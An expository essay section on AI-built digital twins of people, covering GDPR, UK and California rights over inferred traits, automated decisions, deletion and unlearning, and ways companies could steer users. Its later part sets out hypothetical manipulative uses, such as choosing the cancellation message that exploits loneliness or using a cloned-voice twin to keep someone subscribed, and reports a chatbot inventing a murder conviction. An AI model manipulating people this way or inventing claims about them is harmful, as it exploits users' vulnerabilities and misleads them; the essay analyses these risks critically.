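Defenders of open-ended consent can cite medical research, where people who donate blood or health records often agree to future studies that nobody has designed yet, and the results have been valuable. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation, a controller that can't yet state the exact purposes may ask for broad consent to a certain area of research, including research with special category data. It may also ask for consent project by project, or combine the two.

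Researchers who rely on this permission must follow the ethical standards of their field and add safeguards to make up for its missing detail. These can include independent oversight, secure computer systems and limits on further use, and researchers should remove or code people's identities where they can. According to Baker Botts' *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research*, storing data for unspecified "scientific research purposes" isn't allowed. DLA Piper's *EDPB guidelines on scientific research* (2026) explains that researchers must ask for consent again if a project goes beyond what participants could reasonably expect.

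Consent isn't always a suitable legal basis, even in medicine. The EDPB (2021) rules it out where there is a clear imbalance of power between researchers and participants, which it recognises can happen in clinical trials. A sick patient may feel unable to refuse her doctor, and the same reasoning applies to Diego and his clinic.

Oversight makes broad consent reasonable because someone other than the researcher reads each new proposal and can reject it. UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, reviews researchers' applications for access and lets volunteers choose how far to withdraw, from no further contact to no further use of their data. Park and colleagues planned a similar system for their twins, in which other researchers would get open access to combined answers on fixed tasks but would need approval to question individual twins freely.

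Medical studies also rarely lead to decisions about individual volunteers. A researcher who finds that a gene raises the risk of heart disease publishes a result about thousands of people. An employer that questions an applicant's twin is making a decision about her, such as what salary to offer, so broad consent exposes her to a risk that most medical volunteers don't face.

Market research with twins falls in between, since clients usually want combined answers, but it doesn't automatically fall under the rules for scientific research. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that under the EDPB's draft, commercially funded research such as a drug trial can qualify as scientific, while a retailer's analysis of sales data for its marketing strategy clearly doesn't. Scientific research is presumed under the draft to be compatible with whatever purpose the data originally served, so a dating service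 whose shampoo surveys counted as scientific would have one less obstacle to reusing its members' twins. It would still need a legal basis, and if it relied on broad consent, it would have to accept reviewers who could turn away a paying client.

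## Data-protection rights over inferred traits and simulated conversations

Whatever users have agreed to, EU and UK law gives them rights over their personal data, including the right to see it and to have mistakes corrected. Emma's answers to the dating questionnaire are clearly her personal data. Her twin's remark that Japan was her favourite country is a harder case, because the language model apparently made it up. If the remark isn't personal data, these rights don't apply to it.

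### Is an invented sentence personal data?

The main test for personal data comes from *Nowak*, a 2017 EU Court of Justice ruling. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his marked script. The court ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data.

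Emma is invented, but a real user's simulated date would meet the test in all three ways. The remark about Japan describes her travels, the provider generated it to assess her as a partner, and the result affects whether she hears of Michael. A bland line such as "That sounds lovely" reveals almost nothing about her, but the service still uses it to score her. The remark may be false but would still be personal data, since the right to correct inaccurate personal data would otherwise be pointless. The court also treated the comments on Nowak's script as the examiner's personal data, so one transcript can be the personal data of both Emma and Michael.

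A provider could cite *YS*, a 2014 case in which applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for the internal memos in which officials had analysed their applications. The court ruled that the facts about them in the memos were personal data but the legal analysis was not, partly because an applicant can't check a legal analysis for accuracy the way she can check a date of birth. The provider might argue that a simulated date is likewise only its own analysis. That seems right for the general parts of the system, such as the formula that weights CogniPair's modules. It's much less convincing for the dialogue, because Emma can easily check whether she has been to Japan. The court has not ruled on a digital twin, but *Nowak* looks like the closer precedent.

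Bonagiri and colleagues worry about institutions that claim to model only a group, such as "patients like Diego", and therefore no specific person. Under *Nowak*, that defence should fail once the clinic uses the result to decide how to treat Diego.

### When the client doesn't know whose twin it is

Market researchers usually query twins that have no names attached. The leading case on such data, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The board had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz-notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the board first replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people.

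In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed those people's personal opinions, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains. But whether coded data is personal data for a given recipient depends partly on whether that recipient can reasonably identify the person. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

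A provider that can link each twin to a user holds personal data. A shampoo company that learns only that "twin 4127 would pay €6" probably doesn't, so the user behind that twin would have to exercise her data-protection rights against the provider, not the company.

The company may be able to identify someone if it can ask for more detail. Suppose it looks for twins of 34-year-old women in a town of 30,000 adults, where there may be about 250 such women. If one in 1,000 women of that age is a vet and the company finds a twin of a vet, there is about a 78% chance that she is the only 34-year-old woman in town who is a vet. The company may then be able to find her name with a search engine.

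The ruling also leaves the provider with a duty to inform its users. De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of ‘personal data’* stresses that a controller must be open with people even if the data won't be personal for every recipient. Under the ruling, this duty depends on the controller's own position when it collects the data. A provider that already plans to let market researchers query its twins should therefore disclose this before users take the assessment.

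### When an inference becomes sensitive

A provider can end up with special category data without asking a sensitive question. In case C-184/20 (2022), Lithuanian law required certain people in publicly funded jobs to declare their interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including some that named the person's spouse or partner. The Court of Justice ruled that publishing a partner's name counts as processing special category data, because readers can deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.

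Two later rulings make the rule stricter. In the 2023 Meta case, the court held that it makes no difference whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company wanted it. In a 2024 case about a pharmacy that sold through Amazon, the court treated orders for medicines as health data even though some customers might have been buying for someone else.

If a man's twin on a dating service keeps saying yes to other men, the log reveals something about his sexual orientation, perhaps before he has told anyone. The log is special category data even if the twin is wrong. A label such as "prone to depressive episodes" is also special category data, whether or not it is accurate. A provider might derive such a label from an adventure game without asking about health.

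A neuroticism score alone is harder to classify. In the Twin-2K-500 data it correlated with depression at 0.62, so each accounts for about 38% of the variation in the other. If every such correlation counted, the stricter rules for special category data would cover nearly all personality data instead of a sensitive subset. A sensible test would be how the provider uses the score. A provider that uses it to estimate depression is processing health data, while one that uses it only to set how strongly a twin reacts to bad news has a better argument that it is not processing health data. The court hasn't drawn this distinction, so a cautious provider would ask for explicit consent in both cases.

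### Purpose limitation and accuracy

Some duties apply even if no user complains. Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the controller considers how closely the original and new purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and any safeguards.

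A dating service that checks whether simulated matches led to real second dates should easily pass the test for reusing personal data for a new purpose. Letting an employer interview members' twins would do badly on almost every factor, because dating has little to do with hiring, members revealed intimate details to find a partner, and they could miss out on a job. Replacing names with codes wouldn't help, because the employer needs to know whom it might hire. The service would need new consent from members, which would raise all the problems of consent in hiring.

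The accuracy principle requires personal data to be correct and, where necessary, up to date for its purpose. The UK regulator's *Guidance on AI and data protection* advises organisations to record inferences as statistically informed guesses and to note where they came from. This is an easy way to make a profile more accurate. If a player later becomes more outgoing, the record "she is introverted" may no longer be true, but "A game in March 2026 put her extraversion at 32 out of 100" will still be true.

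A twin can also predict a person's behavior correctly while misdescribing the person. In an example from Bonagiri and colleagues, a system correctly predicts that a patient will miss appointments but attributes this to low motivation, when the real cause is unreliable transport. Checking the predictions against attendance records would not expose the mistake, and the clinic might offer encouragement when the patient needs help with transport.

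### Access

Under the GDPR, a user can ask for a copy of her personal data, and the controller normally has a month to provide it. For a digital twin, the copy should include her answers, the trait scores, the simulated dialogue and the compatibility scores. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the copy must be faithful and intelligible, so a list of 40 unexplained module readings wouldn't be enough.

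The applicant whose twin answered five questions about her minimum pay could use this right to find out about them. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a person can generally insist on the names of the organisations that received her data. In another case that year, about a Finnish bank, it held that a customer could learn when and why someone had consulted his data, though usually not which employee had done so. The applicant could therefore expect to learn that the employer had queried her twin, and when. In *Nowak*, the court held that exam questions are not the candidate's personal data, so an employer might withhold a standard list of interview questions, but a question such as "Would she accept €48,125?" is much more clearly about her.

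When someone requests a copy of their data, the copy must not harm other people's rights, so a dating service may have to remove some of what Michael's twin said before it sends Emma the transcript. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that people may also struggle to inspect or correct a representation that exists only as numbers inside a model. They would add a right to know when someone is modelling or simulating you, and a right to see the main inferences the model makes about your mind. The right to know would help most, because people rarely send requests to companies they have never heard of.

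### Correction

Nowak couldn't have used his rights to improve his exam answers. The court explained that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and wrong answers accurately show what a candidate knew on the day. He could have asked for a correction if, for example, someone had mixed up his script with another candidate's.

A provider could likewise argue that the transcript of a simulated date is accurate because it correctly records what the twin generated, just as Nowak's script correctly recorded his mistakes. That may be accurate enough for a log that engineers use to find faults, but not for a match report that presents the Japan trip to Michael as a fact about Emma. She should be able to have the claim removed or marked as false. The provider must also tell anyone who received the claim about the change, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. While the provider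 checks her complaint, she can ask it to store the disputed data without using it.

Complaints about ordinary chatbots raise the same issue. In March 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained to his country's data protection authority after ChatGPT said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI had already added web search to ChatGPT, which made the answer less likely to recur, but the complaint argued that this was not the same as correcting the data.

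Corrections to a twin are unreliable for the same reason. The provider can add "She has never been to Japan" to the twin's instructions, but the twin may then describe a trip to Portugal that she never took. A better fix is to instruct the twin to say when it has no information, though this would make simulated dates less interesting.

Opinions are harder to correct than travel plans because there may be no agreed truth to check them against. A person can still add a statement to an incomplete record. But Bonagiri and colleagues fear that Diego's therapist could start to see his disagreement with the model as a symptom the model had predicted. If so, adding a statement to his file would do little good.

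### Objection, erasure and portability

The right to object applies when a controller relies on legitimate interests or a public task. If a person objects, the controller must stop processing their data unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh the person's interests. For direct marketing, including profiling for it, the right is absolute. If a retailer builds twins from its purchase records to decide which offers to email, a customer can stop it from using her twin for that purpose without giving a reason. If a provider relies on consent, the user can withdraw it instead.

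A user can demand erasure when the provider no longer needs the data, when she withdraws consent and there is no other legal basis, when she successfully objects, or when the processing was unlawful from the start. There are exceptions. For example, an employer may keep the report on a rejected candidate while she could still sue for discrimination. This may also help the candidate, who would need the report as evidence.

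The right to portability lets a person take data to another service in a machine-readable format, but it covers only data she provided, and only if the processing relies on consent or a contract. Under EU regulators' guidelines, "provided" data includes what a company observes, such as a heart rate from a fitness tracker, but not what it infers. A CogniPair player could therefore take her free-text answers and probably her scene choices, and a competitor could use them to build a new twin. She has no portability right to the extraversion score or the simulated dates, although she can get a copy of them through an access request.

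### Rejected after a simulated interview

Suppose a candidate's digital twin scores 52% in a simulated interview, and the employer's software rejects everyone below 60% without anyone reading the report. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision.

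The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An employer would struggle to show that a simulated interview is necessary when it could hold a real one, and applicants' consent is seldom freely given. Even where the contract or consent exception applies, applicants can give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

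A provider may be making an automated decision even if it only supplies a score and leaves the final choice to the employer. The Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *SCHUFA* (2023), where SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score and a lender turned the applicant down. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies could avoid the rule, since the agency made no decision and a person at the lender signed the letter.

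Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, having a recruiter click "reject" doesn't by itself exempt the provider from Article 22. A recruiter who handles 200 reports an hour has 18 seconds for each and will probably follow the score almost every time. If she reads the report, talks to doubtful candidates and sometimes overrules the twin, Article 22 probably doesn't apply. *SCHUFA* doesn't specify how often she would have to disagree.

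If Article 22 does apply, the candidate can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information it wants to withhold to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

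Our candidate might therefore learn that she would have passed with a higher conscientiousness score. With a twin, though, the provider can't calculate this from a formula, because a language model may conduct the interview differently each time. The provider could instead run the interview 100 times with her real score and 100 times with a higher one. If she passed 30 times in the first set and 70 in the second, the score clearly matters. The test would also show that the employer rejected her based on one interview when she would have passed almost a third of identical ones. Asking the language model why it gave her 52% would take less computing, but the answer might be made up, like the trip to Japan.

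Article 22 does not cover smaller judgements that never become a formal decision. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a manager who uses the style that Maya's twin inferred to decide how much independence to give her. The manager makes no single decision that Maya could contest, but over a few years the effect on her career could be as large as that of a rejection. She would have to rely on her rights of access and correction instead.

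### Deleting a twin

How hard it is to delete a twin depends on how the provider built it.

| Form of the twin | What the provider must do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A file of instructions and facts about the user | Delete the file and the stored conversations | Backups and logs at the language model's supplier |
| A small add-on to a model, trained only on this user | Delete the add-on and the data used to train it | Backups |
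| One model trained on many users | Retrain the model without her data | Traces, if the provider uses a shortcut |

Most current twins take the first form. In the last form, training on users' interviews adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and each interview slightly changes many of them. No group of weights belongs to a single user, so the provider can't delete one user's data by removing particular weights. Retraining the model without that user's interview would remove its influence, but retraining is expensive. If 1% of 100,000 users leave each month and ask for deletion, the provider receives 1,000 requests. It could handle them together by retraining once a month, or train ten separate models on a tenth of the users each, so that each request affects only one model.

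"Unlearning" methods try to make a model forget particular data without full retraining. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that compressing a model, a routine way of making it cheaper to run, can bring the forgotten material back. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of what they should have forgotten before compression and 83% after. Newer methods may do better, but a provider that relies on unlearning should test the version of the model it runs.

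Under EDPB Opinion 28/2024, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. A provider whose model meets this condition could argue that the weights contain no personal data to delete. Some models can't meet it because they are designed to reproduce a person. The board's example is a model trained on someone's voice recordings to imitate her voice, and a model trained to answer as a particular user is hard to distinguish from that. A model trained on many people's interviews to predict how strangers answer, like the best-performing one in the study by Park and colleagues, might qualify as anonymous if nobody could recover the interviews from it.

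The same opinion lists what regulators can do about an unlawfully developed model. They can impose a fine, restrict the processing, or order the deletion of part of the dataset. They can also order the developer to delete the model itself if milder measures wouldn't work and deletion is proportionate.

US regulators have already required companies to delete algorithms built with improperly obtained personal data. After the Cambridge Analytica case, the FTC acted in 2021 against Everalbum, whose photo app had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete those pictures, face data it had derived without users' express consent, and the recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built with data that its weight-loss app had collected from children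 without their parents' permission.

These orders avoid the technical problem by destroying the whole model, which also gives companies a strong reason to get permission before training. But they depend on a regulator taking up the case. One user who wants her interview removed from a model shared with 100,000 others has far less leverage, and deleting the model would also destroy the twins of people who want to keep theirs.

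### The UK after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR's definition of personal data when it left the EU. *Nowak* remains part of UK law, although the higher courts can depart from it. *SCHUFA*, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and *EDPS v SRB* came after Brexit, so UK courts may consider them but don't have to follow them.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions from February 2026, so a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions before automating a significant decision. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions that rely even partly on special category data still generally need either explicit consent, or a basis in law or contract combined with a substantial public interest.

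Rejecting the candidate with 52% would therefore often be lawful in the UK, as long as she could challenge the decision. The rejection would probably be unlawful if the interview drew on answers about anxiety. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and the test includes how far profiling produced the result. Decisions by the recruiter who spends 18 seconds on each report should therefore count as solely automated. The Act also confirms that a company answering an access request need only make a reasonable and proportionate search, which might not cover every simulated date in a large archive.

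### California

California's privacy law is clearer than the GDPR about inferred traits. Its definition of personal information expressly includes inferences used to build a profile of a consumer's preferences, psychological trends, attitudes or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see inferences a company generated itself, even from public records. A 2024 amendment added that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. The law also protects job applicants and employees, but it applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so a small provider might be exempt.

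The right to deletion is weaker because it covers only information collected from the consumer. A company can argue that it inferred a user's extraversion score rather than collecting it from her, so it might delete her answers but keep the score. She would still have a right to correct the score if it was inaccurate.

From 1 January 2027, new state rules on automated decisions will cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about matters such as jobs, pay, housing, loans and healthcare. Companies must give notice beforehand, explain the logic on request and usually offer an opt-out. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

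An exception lets employers use a hiring tool without offering an opt-out if they use it solely to assess how well someone could do the job, it works for that purpose, and it doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The evidence on digital twins shows correlations of around 0.20, so an employer would have trouble showing that its simulated interviews work.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. By early December 2026 it had not changed any of the GDPR rights described above. The part that delayed deadlines in the EU's AI Act took effect in July, but the data-protection part is still under negotiation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October. Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger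 Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described Parliament's political groups as still far apart in October.

White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, after EU data protection authorities had warned against it. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a new Article 25a that the Council would add instead. Under it, coded data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify the person, but would become personal again if that party passed it to someone who can. Companies processing data on a controller's behalf would always be covered. Article 25a would largely write the *EDPS v SRB* ruling into the GDPR for clients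 that query unnamed twins.

The Council also supports a new Article 88bis, which would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI with personal data. KIberblick notes that companies would still have to weigh those interests against people's own, and that the right to object would apply whatever the legal basis. But noyb's *AI* argues that the company's interest would automatically prevail and that the safeguards only repeat existing duties. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services oppose letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent.

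If noyb is right, a retailer could turn its customer records into twins with little to stop it except objections from individuals. Sensitive data would get somewhat more protection. Under the Council's text, a new exception would cover sensitive data, such as health data, only if it ended up in a company's training data incidentally. The company would have to delete any it found or, if that isn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. A provider that asks 22 questions about depression collects the answers on purpose, so the exception wouldn't cover them.

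According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the Commission's proposal would have let our rejected candidate's employer treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise text dropped this change, and White's account of the October position doesn't list it among the amendments.

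Access requests remain in dispute. The Commission would let companies refuse a request or charge for it if someone abuses the right for purposes unrelated to data protection. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* adds that a company would need only reasonable grounds to call a request excessive. The German employers' federation BDA wants a change of this kind. In its *Stellungnahme zum Digital-Omnibus der Europäischen Kommission* (2026), it complains that employees use access requests as leverage for severance pay, and regrets a 2023 ruling that companies can't refuse a request just because its motive has nothing to do with data protection. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study predicts the Commission's proposal will weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

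Employers no doubt receive some purely tactical requests. But a candidate who wants the transcript of her simulated interview will often want it for a discrimination claim or a pay negotiation, and an employer could call either purpose unrelated to data protection. The Council would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests, though KIberblick notes that the Council's press release leaves open how much easier.

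## How a company could use simulations to steer a user's choices

A user can learn from an access request what a company predicted about her, but she may not notice how the company uses the prediction. Suppose a dating service's simulations suggest that a small discount would stop her from leaving. When she tries to cancel, the service offers her the discount, and she assumes everyone gets it.

Steering means using a twin's predictions to change what the real person sees, is offered or decides. Much of it is harmless, and a matchmaking service has to influence whom its members meet to be useful. Steering becomes manipulation when the company hides it or exploits a weakness in the person's judgement.

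### Persuasion, personalisation and manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion is open, and people can refuse it. For example, a manager who wants her sales team to work late can argue that they will earn more commission, or offer overtime pay. Coercion is usually open too, but it leaves no acceptable alternative. Someone who is being manipulated doesn't know what is influencing her, so she can't weigh it against her other reasons.

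An influence can be open in this sense even if nobody explains it fully. Few smokers know the psychology behind the pictures on cigarette packets, but they correctly assume that a health authority wants to put them off smoking. If alcohol companies had secretly paid for the pictures to get smokers to drink instead, Susser and colleagues would consider the influence hidden.

People expect ordinary personalisation. A user who tells a dating service that she wants children expects to see people who want them too. She would be much more surprised to learn that the service had picked someone for her because her digital twin sounded lonely.

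Some of Uber's methods for keeping drivers on the road help distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence. Its maps of rider demand mixed predictions with current demand, which Susser and colleagues consider clearly manipulative because it misled drivers. They don't object on the same grounds to messages telling drivers that they are $10 short of an arbitrary earnings total, since drivers can see what Uber is doing. They would worry if Uber secretly tied those totals to a driver's unpaid bills. A digital twin that correctly inferred the driver's money problems would make it easy to set totals this way.

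Strictly speaking, a company manipulates someone only if the hidden influence works. Susser and colleagues therefore also use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. So a company that searches a twin for weak spots can't excuse itself by saying the twin was inaccurate.

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation can be open. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she starts to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk considers this manipulation. He argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would cease to exist whenever the victim saw through it, and governments might then train the public to be alert when they should be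 restraining companies.

Klenk sees manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reason for her to do it. Susser and colleagues argue that a person who notices pressure and gives in to it has acted on a bad reason but has still made her own decision. Their account gives a company something definite to disclose. Disclosure may not be enough on Klenk's account, because a company could disclose its method and still not care whether it shows users a reason to act.

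To judge a particular case, it helps to ask whether the influence is hidden, whether it exploits a weakness such as loneliness, and whose interests it serves. Influence can be manipulative even when it serves the person being influenced, as when friends secretly place articles about the calories in alcohol where someone trying to drink less will see them. But a company is more likely to harm a user when their interests conflict.

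### Sending the message that works best on the twin

Suppose a user opens the cancellation page of a dating service. The service has 20 messages that might change her mind, and it tries each of them on her twin many times. It then follows a simple rule:

Message sent = the message m with the highest A(m)

A(m) is the predicted acceptance, here the share of simulated runs in which the twin stays. If the twin stays in 31% of runs after a discount, 38% after an offer to pause the account, and 44% after a remark that most people her age have already found someone, the service sends the remark.

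The service tested the message in simulation without the user's knowledge, the message plays on her loneliness, and the service gains a month's fee. Yet if the offer to pause had scored highest, the service would have sent her something useful under the same rule. On Klenk's account, the rule is manipulative either way because it includes no check on whether a message gives her a reason to stay. The service could improve the rule by having someone remove the cruel messages before the test.

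The gain from the rule depends on how well the twin's predictions match the user's real reactions. Assume that both follow a bell curve across the messages. The highest of 20 values drawn from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If predictions and reactions have a correlation of r, the expected real gain over a randomly chosen message is:

Expected gain = r × 1.87 standard deviations

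A twin with a correlation of 0.2 gives a gain of about 0.37 standard deviations, and one with a correlation of 0.7 gives 1.31. Suppose an average message gives the user a 30% chance of staying, and the messages have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The rule would then raise her chance to about 32% with the weaker twin and 36.5% with the stronger one. It would also pick a worse-than-average message about 35% of the time with the weaker twin, compared with 5% with the stronger one. Writing more messages helps less than improving the twin, since even 1,000 messages would raise the weaker twin's gain only to 0.65 standard deviations.

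The correlation in this formula is across messages for one person, and it measures whether the messages that work best on the twin also work best on that person. Published twin studies rarely measure this. The 0.20 correlation Peng and colleagues found is across people, so it can't be put directly into the formula. A twin might correctly show that a user is easier to persuade than her neighbour without showing which message would persuade her.

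The closest published test used messages to help people stop smoking. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) used ratings from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or planned to within a month. Each smoker had rated ten messages on five-point scales. Each twin received one smoker's profile and seven of that smoker's rated messages, then predicted the ratings of the other three. The best twins predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on whether the rating was for content, help with cravings or help with quitting. Language models without the smoker's past ratings reached at most 39%, even with the full profile.

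A company may therefore learn more from which past messages a user liked than from her profile. But some of the improvement could come from learning that a smoker gives everything high marks, which doesn't help to choose between messages. Han and colleagues also found that people rated the messages the twins ranked highest above randomly chosen ones. The researchers picked these messages from the whole pool, not separately for each smoker, and didn't measure whether anyone smoked less. An app that openly chose messages this way for people who wanted to quit would be a good example of harmless steering.

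Simulated customers can also be too easy to persuade. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent at a Chinese matchmaking service and parents seeking partners for their adult children, 793 of which led to a payment. For 374 of the conversations, Chen gave a language model the parent's profile and the conversation up to a certain point, and asked it to write the parent's next message. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price.

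The error was largest after a sales pitch, when simulated customers seemed to be considering a purchase 75% of the time and real customers 45%. After a neutral question, there was almost no difference. A company that used such simulations to choose messages would therefore overrate the pushy ones. When Chen told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient, the simulated non-buyers became more realistic, but the simulated buyers became too reluctant. The profiles were mostly demographic, so twins built from richer data might do better. Until they do, choosing messages this way could annoy users without making the company money.

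### Removing and reordering options

A service can also influence a choice by deciding which options the user sees. A CogniPair user, for example, might never hear about a potential match if either person's twin turned the other down. Ye and colleagues accurately describe the system as a way of "modeling and guiding social influence between individuals", since it guides people before they have met.

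Nobody can date 300 people, so a dating service has to filter them. If it uses digital twins to reject 270 of the 300, and 5% of those rejections are wrong, the user misses 13 or 14 people she would have liked. She can't complain because she never hears about them, and the service doesn't learn of its mistakes because the dates never take place. It could measure them by occasionally introducing users it had rejected as a match, provided that it told them.

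Reordering is milder because every option remains available, but it can still change decisions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that simply ranking sponsored products higher in an AI shopping chat led more people to choose them. A dating service could put the people her twin liked best at the top of her list only in the week before her subscription renews. Each profile would be genuine, but she would wrongly assume the order reflected how well they suited her.

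Twins are less useful for designing misleading menus. Shops sometimes add an option that is clearly worse than another to make the better one look more attractive. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* didn't detect this "attraction effect" in twins. The twins predicted people's choices between two options with 58% accuracy. A company that tested its price list only on twins could therefore miss a trick that works on people, though it could still find it by experimenting on its customers.

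### Compatibility scores and scripted openers

Both people see a score, such as the 87% in Emma and Michael's match report, before they meet. If they believe it, they may forgive an awkward start that would have ended the date had the score been 55%. The score would then help cause the result it predicts, and the service could count a second date as evidence that its predictions work. A dishonest service could also raise the score for someone who was about to cancel.

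Even an honest service has a reason to make a match look better than it is. *Study links accurately guessing a first date's personality to reduced chances* (Solis-Moreira, 2020) reports on research suggesting that romantic interest depends more on a positive first impression than an accurate one. Accuracy may help people rule out a bad match, but it may also make them too critical. A service could therefore argue that an overly positive report gives a promising couple a chance, but it could use the same argument to defend almost any exaggeration.

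Scripted openers are easier to defend because many people want help with writing. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026) describes interviews with 45 dating app users, 23 of whom had used AI to write their messages. Most of the 23 didn't feel they were cheating and said AI helped them sound more like themselves. One called herself "great in person but terrible at texting".

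An opener based on a simulation can give the sender an advantage the recipient doesn't know about. If the service has tried ten openers on Michael's twin, Emma can send the one that got the best response, and Michael may think she happens to share his enthusiasm. He might suspect that AI wrote it, as six in ten dating app users believe they have received such a message, but he would be less likely to suspect that the service had tested it on a simulation of him.

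### A twin with a familiar voice

A twin could also speak to the user directly, perhaps in her own voice or that of someone she has been dating. In *Data-Driven AI Avatars for Valuation in Dating Scenarios*, a study with nine participants, Baradari, Polimetla and Maes (2025) tested MIT's dating dashboard and talking avatar against an ordinary dating profile.

The dashboard and the avatar, which had a cloned voice, used data that included volunteers' ChatGPT memories, LinkedIn activity and smartphone patterns. According to the MIT Media Lab, both gave participants a more accurate impression of the person than the ordinary profile did. The dashboard led to more accurate personality assessments but took more mental effort. The avatar was more engaging and enjoyable, but it raised concerns about trust and emotional investment.

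Nine people are too few to show how large these differences are. But if the differences are real, a service that makes money from the time people spend on it would earn more with the avatar, even though the dashboard would tell users more about the person they might date.

A service could use avatars to keep a user subscribed as well as to entertain her. When she thinks about cancelling, the twin of a man she has met twice could tell her how much it enjoyed their last conversation. Her own twin could tell her, in her own voice, that she always gives up too early. A label saying "AI" would not reveal that the service had instructed the twin to keep her subscribed. The service would also be using her trust in a real person, or in herself, to influence her.

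### Estimating the highest price a user would pay

A provider can test a series of prices on a user's digital twin, then offer the user a price just below the highest one the twin accepts. Suppose three people would pay at most €12, €20 and €35 a month for a dating service. If everyone pays the same price, the service earns the most by charging €20, which two of them would accept, for a total of €40 a month. With a perfect estimate of each person's limit, it could collect almost €67.

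The person with €12 gains because she can now afford to join, much as students benefit from student discounts. The one who would pay €35 loses nearly €15 a month compared with the single price. If the twin wrongly estimates the second person's limit at €25, he refuses and the service loses a customer who would have paid €20.

A user may have a high price limit because she has more money or wants the service more, and neither is a weakness. The limit reflects a vulnerability if it is high because she has just been through a divorce and dreads the weekends. She sees the price but doesn't know that only she gets it, so the influence stays hidden unless the service tells her.

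### CVS Health's simulated patients

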